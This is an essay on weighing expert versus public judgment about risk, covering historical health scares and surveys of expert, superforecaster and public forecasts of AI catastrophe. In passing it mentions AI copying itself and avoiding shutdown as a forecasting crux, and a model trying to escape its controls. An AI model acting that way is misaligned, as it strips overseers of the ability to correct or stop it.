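In 1976, after a new swine flu infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey, leading flu experts unanimously advised President Ford to vaccinate the whole country. A health group founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader was among the few objectors, and said everyone was being too alarmist. The epidemic never came. The government stopped the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease among vaccinated people, after about 40 million had received the vaccine. An outsider who moved from the experts' view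 towards the Nader group's would have got closer to the truth.

Only the fourth case, food irradiation, involved much public fear. Even there, American regulators first withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 because animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. The World Health Organization concluded in 1981 that irradiated food was safe, but many shoppers still avoided it.

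### The critics and the reply

Hansen and Tickner's chapter grew out of an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In a response, *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) praised the idea of checking the record but objected to how the researchers decided that a risk was real. According to Cox, they treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and reported statistical associations as proven causes. Such criteria can classify a nonexistent risk as real, which could explain why the researchers found so few false positives. The 28 "real risks" include monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that American regulators consider safe.

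The Scientific Alliance, a British group, complained on Cambridge Network's website that the threshold of "high confidence" was the authors' subjective judgment, and that their definition ignored any scare that hadn't led to regulation. The group also mistakenly said that the authors had listed the MMR vaccine as an undecided case, when they had listed it as an unregulated alarm.

Hansen and Tickner concede that their categories are somewhat subjective and that other researchers might count differently. They reply that they made their method transparent so others could repeat it, and that with so many cases they are confident genuine regulatory false positives are few. This doesn't answer Cox, because anyone who repeated the method with the same criteria would make the same errors. Hansen and Tickner also say that false positives are "few and far between as compared to false negatives". But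 the agency had deliberately collected false negatives, cases in which early warnings went unheeded, so the comparison doesn't show which mistake is more common.

### Two better samples

The sociologist Allan Mazur started with a list of public controversies over technology between 1948 and 1971. Another researcher had made the list in the 1970s, before the truth about many of the warnings was known. According to a review of Mazur's book, Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he judged 18 of the 31 warnings valid and 13 mistaken. That is 58% valid, although a sample this small is compatible with anything from about 40% to 75%. This rate probably overstates how often the public is right when experts are calm, because the list included only warnings that became national controversies, and scientists had issued some of them.

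Fears about local cancer clusters roughly fit the case of an alarmed public and calm experts. In *Cancer clusters in the USA* (2012), Goodman, Naiman and colleagues reviewed reports of 428 official investigations since 1990 into suspected clusters. Across them, investigators examined 567 types or groups of cancer and confirmed an excess in 72 (13%). They found some evidence linking the cancers to a suspected exposure in three investigations, and a clear cause in only one, a cluster of lung-lining cancers around Charleston, South Carolina. Twelve of the 19 patients there had worked at a naval shipyard, and doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers.

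Even the confirmed excesses may have been coincidences. Cancer is common, so some neighbourhoods will have unusually many cases by chance, and those are the neighbourhoods where people become worried. Testing for an excess only after someone has noticed one will confirm more coincidences than testing neighbourhoods at random.

Only three of the 428 investigations (0.7%) found a possible cause, but the share of fears that were justified may be higher. Local clusters involve few patients, and *Cancer Cluster Investigations* notes that such studies cannot demonstrate causality. Goodman and colleagues also left out workplace clusters, which have been more informative, and investigations that began with a known chemical spill. Even if investigators had missed nine real causes for every one they found, only 7% of these alarms would have been right. An outsider who knows nothing about a new residential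 cluster except that it has been reported could reasonably start by assuming a few per cent chance that the alarm is right.

### Three scares and the studies that tested them

In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues described 12 children with bowel problems, most of whom had autism, and suggested a link with the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR). Parents or doctors recalled that the first signs of autism had appeared within two weeks of the injection. But as *Vaccine Safety* points out, the study had no proper comparison with unvaccinated children, and signs of autism often appear at about the age when children get this vaccine.

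By a rough calculation, the timing was weak evidence against the vaccine. Suppose 600,000 children a year get the vaccine and 1% of them would develop autism anyway. If the times when parents first notice signs are spread evenly over the year around the injection, about 230 families a year will notice them in the two weeks after it by coincidence. Stories like those of the 12 children would therefore be easy to find whether or not the vaccine was harmful, so their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

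Wakefield had also received money from a lawyer's office connected to children in the study, according to *Vaccine Myth-Buster*. Ten co-authors later withdrew the paper's interpretation, and the journal eventually retracted the paper. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, but many parents were frightened. *The influence of maternal mental illness on vaccination uptake in children* reports that MMR vaccination among the British children studied fell from 93% in 1993–1998 to 87% in 1999–2004.

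Very strong evidence soon supported the experts' confidence. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism* (2019), researchers followed 657,461 Danish children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The rate was 7% lower among vaccinated children (95% confidence interval: 15% lower to 2% higher). Dolan (2026) reports in *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* that a study of more than 2.5 million children also found no link.

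The alarm has persisted despite this evidence and now has political support. According to CBS News' *RFK Jr.'s quiet hunt for autism culprits stalls*, President Trump, who has publicly blamed vaccines for rising autism, ordered a reduction in childhood vaccines in August 2026, although his health secretary had produced no evidence of a link. An outsider who still splits the difference on this question gives weight to a belief that no longer depends on the evidence.

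The fear that power lines cause childhood cancer had a better basis. In 1979 Nancy Wertheimer and Ed Leeper reported that children in Denver who had died of cancer were more likely than other children to have lived near wiring that carried high currents. In 2000 Anders Ahlbom and colleagues combined nine later studies, covering 3,247 children with leukaemia and 10,400 without it. They found no increased risk for more than 99% of the children. For the few with the strongest magnetic fields at home, the risk was about twice as high, possibly because of flaws in how the studies chose their participants.

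If those electromagnetic fields really do double the risk, they cause fewer than one in a hundred cases of childhood leukaemia. This is consistent with Mazur's view in *True Warnings and False Alarms* that research does not support claims of a noticeable increase. Hansen and Tickner put electromagnetic fields among the unresolved cases, which is also fair. As with mad cow disease, whether there is any harm is a separate question from how much there is. An outsider could reasonably give some credence to a small effect and almost none to a large one.

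Silicone breast implants are a less clear example because regulators did act. In 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted them, after manufacturers failed to prove them safe and many women blamed them for diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Two years later, researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared 749 women who had implants with 1,498 who didn't, and found such diseases about equally often in both groups. But so few women had fallen ill that the study couldn't rule out a nearly threefold increase in risk.

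A 1996 survey of 395,543 female health professionals, 10,830 of them with breast implants, estimated the risk more precisely. Women with implants reported connective tissue disease 24% more often than women without them, and an increase above 41% was unlikely. Inaccurate self-reports may explain some of the difference. In 1999 an Institute of Medicine committee concluded that the evidence did not show that implants caused these diseases. The restrictions on silicone implants ended in 2006.

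The experts were therefore right that implants did not cause a large increase in these diseases, though the question isn't completely settled. In 2018 a study of nearly 100,000 women reported higher rates of a few rare conditions, but the Food and Drug Administration disputed its methods. Doctors have also found that implants, mostly ones with a textured surface, can cause a rare lymphoma. The alarm in 1992 was about other diseases, so this finding does little to vindicate it.

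### Radon, where the experts worried more

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from uranium in the ground. Researchers first learned that it causes lung cancer by studying miners, who breathed far more of it than householders do. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues combined 13 European studies of radon in homes, covering 7,148 people with lung cancer and 14,208 without. The risk of lung cancer rose by about 16% for every additional 100 becquerels of radon per cubic metre of air. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates that radon causes about 21,000 deaths a year in the country, mostly among smokers.

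Experts are concerned about radon, yet most American homeowners have never tested for it. Radon has no smell, comes from nature rather than a company, and causes cancers that nobody can distinguish from those caused by smoking. People would probably ignore a gas like this whether or not it was dangerous, so their calm is almost no evidence that it is safe (its likelihood ratio is close to 1). An outsider who averaged the public's view with the experts' would underestimate the risk.

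### What set the good alarms apart?

Some of the true warnings came from people who knew something the experts had missed. The Cumbrian farmers knew how their sheep behaved, and anyone could see that the cat's death weakened the official argument about BSE. The parents in the MMR scare, however, had noticed a coincidence in timing that would have occurred anyway.

It also matters whether the experts' evidence could have revealed the harm. The American committee that allowed leaded petrol in 1926 relied on a study too short to detect slow poisoning, while the Danish researchers followed hundreds of thousands of children for years. Both groups were reassuring, but only the Danish researchers had evidence that could justify reassurance. The Mayo Clinic study falls between the two, since it could rule out a very large risk from implants but not a moderate one.

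Another useful sign is whether a suspected link holds up as studies get larger and better. The link between smoking and lung cancer held up when researchers followed healthy people over time instead of questioning patients. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism disappeared when researchers compared large groups of children.

Mazur looked for ways to tell, at the time of a warning, whether it was valid. He found that warnings from normal research at a recognised scientific institution were more often valid than those from a government agent or a citizens' group. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more often valid than those that appeared amid other health scares. Heavy publicity made no difference to how often warnings were valid. These findings give an outsider reason to doubt public alarm that has no research behind it, and reason not to treat extra news coverage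 as extra evidence. Rachel Carson is one exception. She was right that the pesticide DDT damaged wildlife, although she gave her warning as a writer rather than as a researcher at an institution, and at a time when other health scares were in the news.

Thirty-one cases are too few to establish rules like these. Suppose 12 of the 16 cases with some feature were valid, compared with 6 of the 15 without it. A gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about one time in 19, and checking several features makes finding one more likely. The other cases in this section are an even weaker sample, because they are famous and their outcomes were known before anyone compared them.

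The questions about missing knowledge and the experts' evidence have a firmer basis, because they follow from the arithmetic of likelihood ratios and don't depend on these cases. If an outsider finds that the alarmed people don't know anything the experts missed, and that the experts' studies could have detected the harm, the outsider should stay close to the experts' figure.

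## What do experts, forecasters and the public expect from AI?

On some questions about AI, the public is the least worried group. In May and June 2026, researchers asked AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for the chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) were 62% for the experts, 70% for the superforecasters and 35% for the public. An outsider who split the difference between the experts and the public would put the chance at about 48%, which is lower than the experts' estimate.

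The survey is part of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a carefully chosen group of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths worldwide is a low threshold for a period of more than 24 years, and a large cyberattack could do $100 billion in damage without killing anyone.

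The panel also forecast the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Researchers asked about a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' median forecasts without any assumption about progress.

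| Experts' median for AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Two experts who agree about how dangerous a given AI system would be can give very different estimates of risk because one expects such systems sooner. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

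The institute's summary of the survey gives catastrophe medians only for the experts. But the institute also collects forecasts from four leading AI models, whose median for AI catastrophe is 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. In July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark, so these figures deserve some attention. However, the models were probably trained on much of the same published material, including earlier expert estimates, so their forecasts aren't independent. Their estimates for 2050 also range widely, from 1.5% to 7.5%.

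### A panel with much higher numbers

Another group of experts seems far more alarmed than the LEAP experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then answer again. For 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they judged, the specialists put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 10% or more if companies and governments carry on as they are.

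Much of this gap comes from different definitions of a catastrophe. LEAP's definition requires more than 800 million deaths. MIT's Delphi study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also includes events that kill no one. Its examples of a catastrophe are more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or civilisation-scale intangible harm, such as the collapse of privacy or democratic norms.

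The estimates are closer when the definitions are more alike. The LEAP experts put the chance of the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage at 62%, and the chance that it would happen by 2031, if it happened at all, at one in four. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of it happening by 2031. Medians don't multiply exactly, but this is a reasonable guide. The result is close to the Delphi panel's figures for single risks, though 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million.

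The panels also contain different people. The Delphi study included risk managers at banks and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, professors and government policymakers. The Delphi study's main figures are means, which a few very high answers can raise, whereas LEAP reports medians.

Some of the Delphi answers are hard to accept even under the wide definition. Experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, even if companies and governments make sensible efforts to prevent it. The list includes exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. Suppose that, without those efforts, 18 risks each have a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe and the other six each have a 5% chance. If the risks were independent, there would be an 89% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The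 risks surely overlap, but the question format may also have raised the numbers. Experts had to spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and may have given some to every level just because it was listed.

### The same question for all three groups

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament asked AI experts, superforecasters and the public about human extinction caused by AI. These were the medians.

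| AI causes human extinction | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Public | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The public's median falls between those of the AI experts and the superforecasters for every date, so the two groups with some claim to skill differ most. The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 and 8 times for 2100.

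The AI experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 12%, and the superforecasters' was 2.13%. In both groups, the median for extinction was about a fifth or a quarter as high. The two groups therefore seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a catastrophe would happen, rather than whether it would kill everyone.

Part of the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. In 2022, superforecasters gave only about a 20% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AI had reached human level. When they assumed that human-level AI, or AI at least as transformative, would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, to 1%.

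The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. Among experts and superforecasters combined, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Most of the 29 AI experts' estimates were spread between one in a thousand and near certainty, so knowing that their median was 3% is little help in guessing what any particular expert thinks.

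Some of the agreement that did exist may have come from the background material, which listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them 5%. If participants stayed close to that number because they had just read it, their answers are less independent than they seem.

The tournament's four months of discussion did little to close the gap. Its AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%. Four years later, after AI had improved faster than most forecasters expected, LEAP's experts put it at 5%. Some experts may have become more optimistic, but it seems more likely that the estimates differ because the panels had different members.

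### How fragile are the public's numbers?

The public looks much more frightened in opinion polls than in LEAP. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In another poll in September 2026, after public warnings from several people in the industry, about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

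These answers are hard to reconcile with a median of 35% for an event that kills 50 people. Any disaster in which AI destroyed humanity would also kill 50 people, so the smaller disaster must be at least as likely. The samples differ, and the poll question has no deadline, while the 35% estimate covers only the years to 2050. But many people probably choose "somewhat likely" to express worry rather than a probability above one half. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans said AI was at least somewhat likely to end the human race, and 36% said the same of a worldwide inability to have children.

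People express much less worry when the question is worded differently. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that 66% of Americans thought extinction from AI within ten years was "not at all likely", and 46% thought the same about the next 50 years. When the researchers asked for the most likely cause of human extinction, 42% chose nuclear war and only 4% chose AI.

The change of format in the tournament's follow-up had a far larger effect, lowering the public's median estimate for extinction from any cause from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. The follow-up didn't ask about AI separately. But if the new format had lowered the public's 2% estimate for AI extinction by a factor of only 750, it would have been about 0.003%, far below the superforecasters' estimate instead of above it.

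People's answers can also change within an evening. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at Harvard before and after about an hour of talk and discussion on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies continued largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

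The move from one answer box to the next exaggerates the change, because the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9% and most people gave the same answer twice. People new to the subject changed their answers most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine gave a higher answer after the talk and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two gave a lower answer and none gave a higher one. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and Soares, who gave the talk and co-wrote the book, also co-wrote the study. Still, the results are a reason to think that many lay estimates depend on which argument people heard last.

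The public can also dislike AI without expecting it to cause a disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in spring 2026, 42% of LEAP's public sample expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of the experts and 69.8% of the superforecasters. Among the public, 36.9% thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, and 39% thought it would make them worse.

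The same survey may help explain why the public's figure was lower, at 35%. The public expected AI to complete software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with 80% success, in 2037. The experts expected this in 2030 and the superforecasters in 2028. People who expect weaker AI have less reason to expect a large accident by 2050, so the public's lower figure may come from underestimating AI progress rather than from a considered view that AI is safe.

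### Why did eight weeks of argument change so little?

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics to find out why thoughtful people disagree so much about it. They discussed existential catastrophe, roughly human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% over eight weeks, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said that the project's arguments were not what had changed their minds.

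The organisers chose participants because their views differed, so the gap between 20% and 0.12% doesn't show how far apart typical experts and forecasters are. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement.

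Misunderstanding and lack of effort don't seem to explain the gap. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also agreed that AI would become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks.

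The worried group and the sceptics disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass humans at everything, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The worried group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being.

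Participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds about the long-term risk. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But the institute expected the answer to one of the top questions to narrow the gap between the two groups' median members by only about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Questions about economic effects and many measures of AI progress mattered even less.

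The two groups disagreed because they had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct suddenly. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps.

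Readers of the results disagreed about which side this favours. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a longer argument than someone who predicts more of the same. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade forecasters with good records is strong evidence against it. Both have a point, because the base rates that superforecasters rely on will mislead them if AI does break with the past, but a long argument can fail at any step.

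For both groups, a highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds, which suggests that the participants' opinions weren't independent. Being swayed by peers can be sensible, since they may have good reasons, but 11 similar answers may then amount to far fewer than 11 separate judgments.

### Who has predicted AI best so far?

Past accuracy might show which group deserves more trust. By mid-2025, the outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, covering subjects such as AI, renewable energy and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The public did much worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants, according to the institute's *What did forecasters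 get right and wrong*.

But experts and superforecasters differed on AI. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened on three tests of language models and in a mathematics contest.

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
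| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four outcomes were independent, the likelihood ratio in favour of the experts would be about 65. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

The experts' advantage may also reflect a general tendency to expect fast progress. The tournament's climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off than the superforecasters about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Someone who had trusted specialists over superforecasters about new technology because of the AI results would have done worse on these questions.

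Experts and superforecasters predicted better than the public, but individually they did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that continued the current trend. Both formulas did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well they would predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

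Good short-term forecasters didn't share a particular view of the long-term risks. Participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with any of their estimates of various risks by 2100. Predicting a test score requires knowing how fast models improve, whereas predicting extinction also requires knowing what much more capable models would do and how people would respond.

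More recent forecasts also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it less. Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. This was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI reached 94% that September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

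AI researchers outside the panel also underestimated AI's progress. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 of them was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Company leaders came closer, though they were usually a little too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth.

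Superforecasters have since changed their views on progress more than the experts have. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of how important a technology AI would be by 2040 rose by 0.39 points on LEAP's ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for the experts and 0.07 for the public. Superforecasters now expect AI that outperforms most professionals in every mainly non-physical job in 2047, slightly earlier than the experts, who expect it in 2050. Superforecasters are therefore no longer the sceptics about AI progress, but their higher figure for an event with 50 deaths isn't evidence that they have also moved closer to the experts on catastrophe.

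### Who counts as an expert on AI?

Someone can be an expert at building AI, at making it safe, or at predicting its effects on society, but few people are experts at all three. A person who trains language models may know little about how governments respond to disasters or how hard it would be to kill a billion people. The figures people call expert opinion come from very different groups.

| Group | Question | Median |
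|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment (no date) | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Worried experts in the collaboration, 2023 | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential risk, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause by 2100 | 25% |

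The groups answered different questions, and some people at the summit thought disempowerment much more likely than extinction. But the order of the groups is also roughly what you would expect if people who already worry about AI are more likely to end up in the groups at the bottom of the table.

The survey of AI researchers has the widest reach, because it invites people who have published at leading conferences, whatever they think about risk. Its mean was 16.2%, more than three times its median, so a minority of researchers must be very worried. Only 17% of those invited to the 2022 survey replied, so critics suspect that worried researchers are more likely to respond. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, and concedes that its brief description of the 2022 survey may have contributed.

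Career choice can skew a sample of experts more than uneven survey response does, enough to turn a worried minority into a majority. As a rough illustration, suppose 20% of AI researchers are very worried. If 25% of them answer a survey, compared with 15% of the rest, the overall response rate is 17% and the worried make up 29% of the replies. If instead 10% of the worried researchers go into AI safety, compared with 1% of the others, the worried make up 71% of safety researchers, before any of them has learned anything new.

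Safety researchers may still be right. They have usually spent more time on the question than other AI researchers, and some may have entered the field because they understood the evidence better. But this selection makes their shared worry weaker evidence than the same worry in a group chosen at random. Better evidence would come from people whose views changed after they began the work, particularly if they started out unconcerned. Selection may also work in the other direction at companies that build AI, since people who think AI will kill everyone have a reason not to work there.

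Several specialists have warned about AI in the past few months. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI with human feedback, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

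In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This shows that concern extends beyond a few prominent people, but it isn't an estimate of the risk. A researcher could reasonably want to stop because of a 2% chance of catastrophe, while another who puts the chance at 20% might think that stopping would only let a more careless company take the lead.

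People in the industry may also have reasons to exaggerate. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) mentions the cynical view that AI companies like to talk up the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. If company leaders would have warned of extinction whether or not they believed in it, their warnings have a likelihood ratio close to 1, like the tobacco companies' denials. But in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that the fear is not a marketing stunt, and that executives and senior researchers often tone it down in the press to sound sensible.

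Unlike the tobacco companies, AI companies have incentives both to overstate and to understate the risks of their products. Describing AI as enormously powerful may attract investors, but warning that it is very dangerous may attract regulators and drive away customers. An outsider can't tell from these incentives alone whether company estimates are too high or too low. A researcher who gives up a job to issue a warning is probably sincere but can still be wrong, as the parents in the MMR scare were. Employees do have one clear advantage over outside forecasters because they can test models before anyone else sees them. If one of those models has tried to escape its controls, a description of what it did would be more useful to an outsider than the employee's estimate of the probability of extinction.

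## How should the groups be weighted on catastrophic AI risk?

In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and superforecasters put it at 2.13%. An outsider could adopt either figure, give the groups equal weight, trust their own analysis of AI, or decide that nobody's numbers are good enough to use, and each option has serious defenders.

### Experts or superforecasters?

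Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, makes a case for each group in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier understand it, an outsider should lean towards the experts. The case for superforecasters is their record of accuracy, though it comes mostly from short-term geopolitical questions.

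The main worry about the experts is selection, since people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also describe the AI safety community as insular and suggest that giving a high estimate has become a way to show commitment to the cause. Karger points out that selection could also have lowered the experts' figure, because the most worried may have been too busy to spend 50 hours on a tournament. He doubts that this had much effect, because the experts' answers were similar to those in earlier surveys.

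Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments should rely on any of these forecasts. But they say that anyone who does should prefer the superforecasters', because research has found that people trained in forecasting do better than domain experts. The tournament's early results don't support this for AI, where the experts came closer on all four resolved tests of progress.

They also explain why a good record may be weak evidence that a forecaster judges very small risks well. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take roughly 100 million forecasts to show reliably, on a standard scoring rule, that this forecaster is worse. A superforecaster could therefore exaggerate tiny risks enormously without noticeably damaging their record.

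That calculation mixes rare events with ordinary ones, and a test of only rare events would need far fewer questions. If someone assigns a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none happens, 1% was probably too high, because this would occur only about 5% of the time if the figure were right. Showing that 1 in 10,000 is too high would take about 30,000 events. Even then, skill at predicting rare storms or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

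The superforecasters were a selected group too. Karger says that three superforecasters he tried to recruit declined because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks. Those who took part may therefore be more worried than superforecasters in general. Nobody has a record of predicting global catastrophes, and this counts against both groups equally. It is therefore hard to defend deferring completely to either one.

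### The case for modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues for applying the equal weight view to almost every question, an approach he calls modesty. Suppose Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice, an equally good judge with the same information, is 40% sure. On this view, both should move to 60%. If Adam then moves back towards 80% because his reasons still seem good to him, he counts them twice.

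Lewis recommends believing what the relevant experts agree on rather than splitting the difference with everyone. He compares an amateur's judgment to a sundial and an expert's to an atomic clock, because checking the sundial adds almost no information once you have read the clock. If the experts disagree, he recommends not being confident of any answer.

The tournament's AI experts disagreed widely about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor note that a quarter of them put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, while another quarter put it at 12% or more. When several groups could claim to be the experts, Lewis suggests checking whether contact between them moved opinion in one direction. Karger reports that in the tournament, the median estimate for extinction fell from 6% to 3% among the AI experts and from 0.5% to 0.38% among the superforecasters.

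Karger warns that news at the time could have caused the change, so it may not favour the sceptics. Something similar happened in the Forecasting Research Institute's later project with worried and sceptical participants. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and the institute reports that three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

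Modesty can also distort pooled estimates. Suppose Adam says 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each arrive at 40%. The average is 53%. But if Beatrice has already moved to 60% out of respect for Adam and reports that instead, the average becomes 60%, because Adam's opinion counts one and a half times. Lewis proposes that people report what they would believe on their own reasoning separately from what they believe after hearing others. If a survey of AI experts collects only final figures, readers can't tell how many of the experts are repeating their colleagues' estimates.

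### When may you trust your own analysis?

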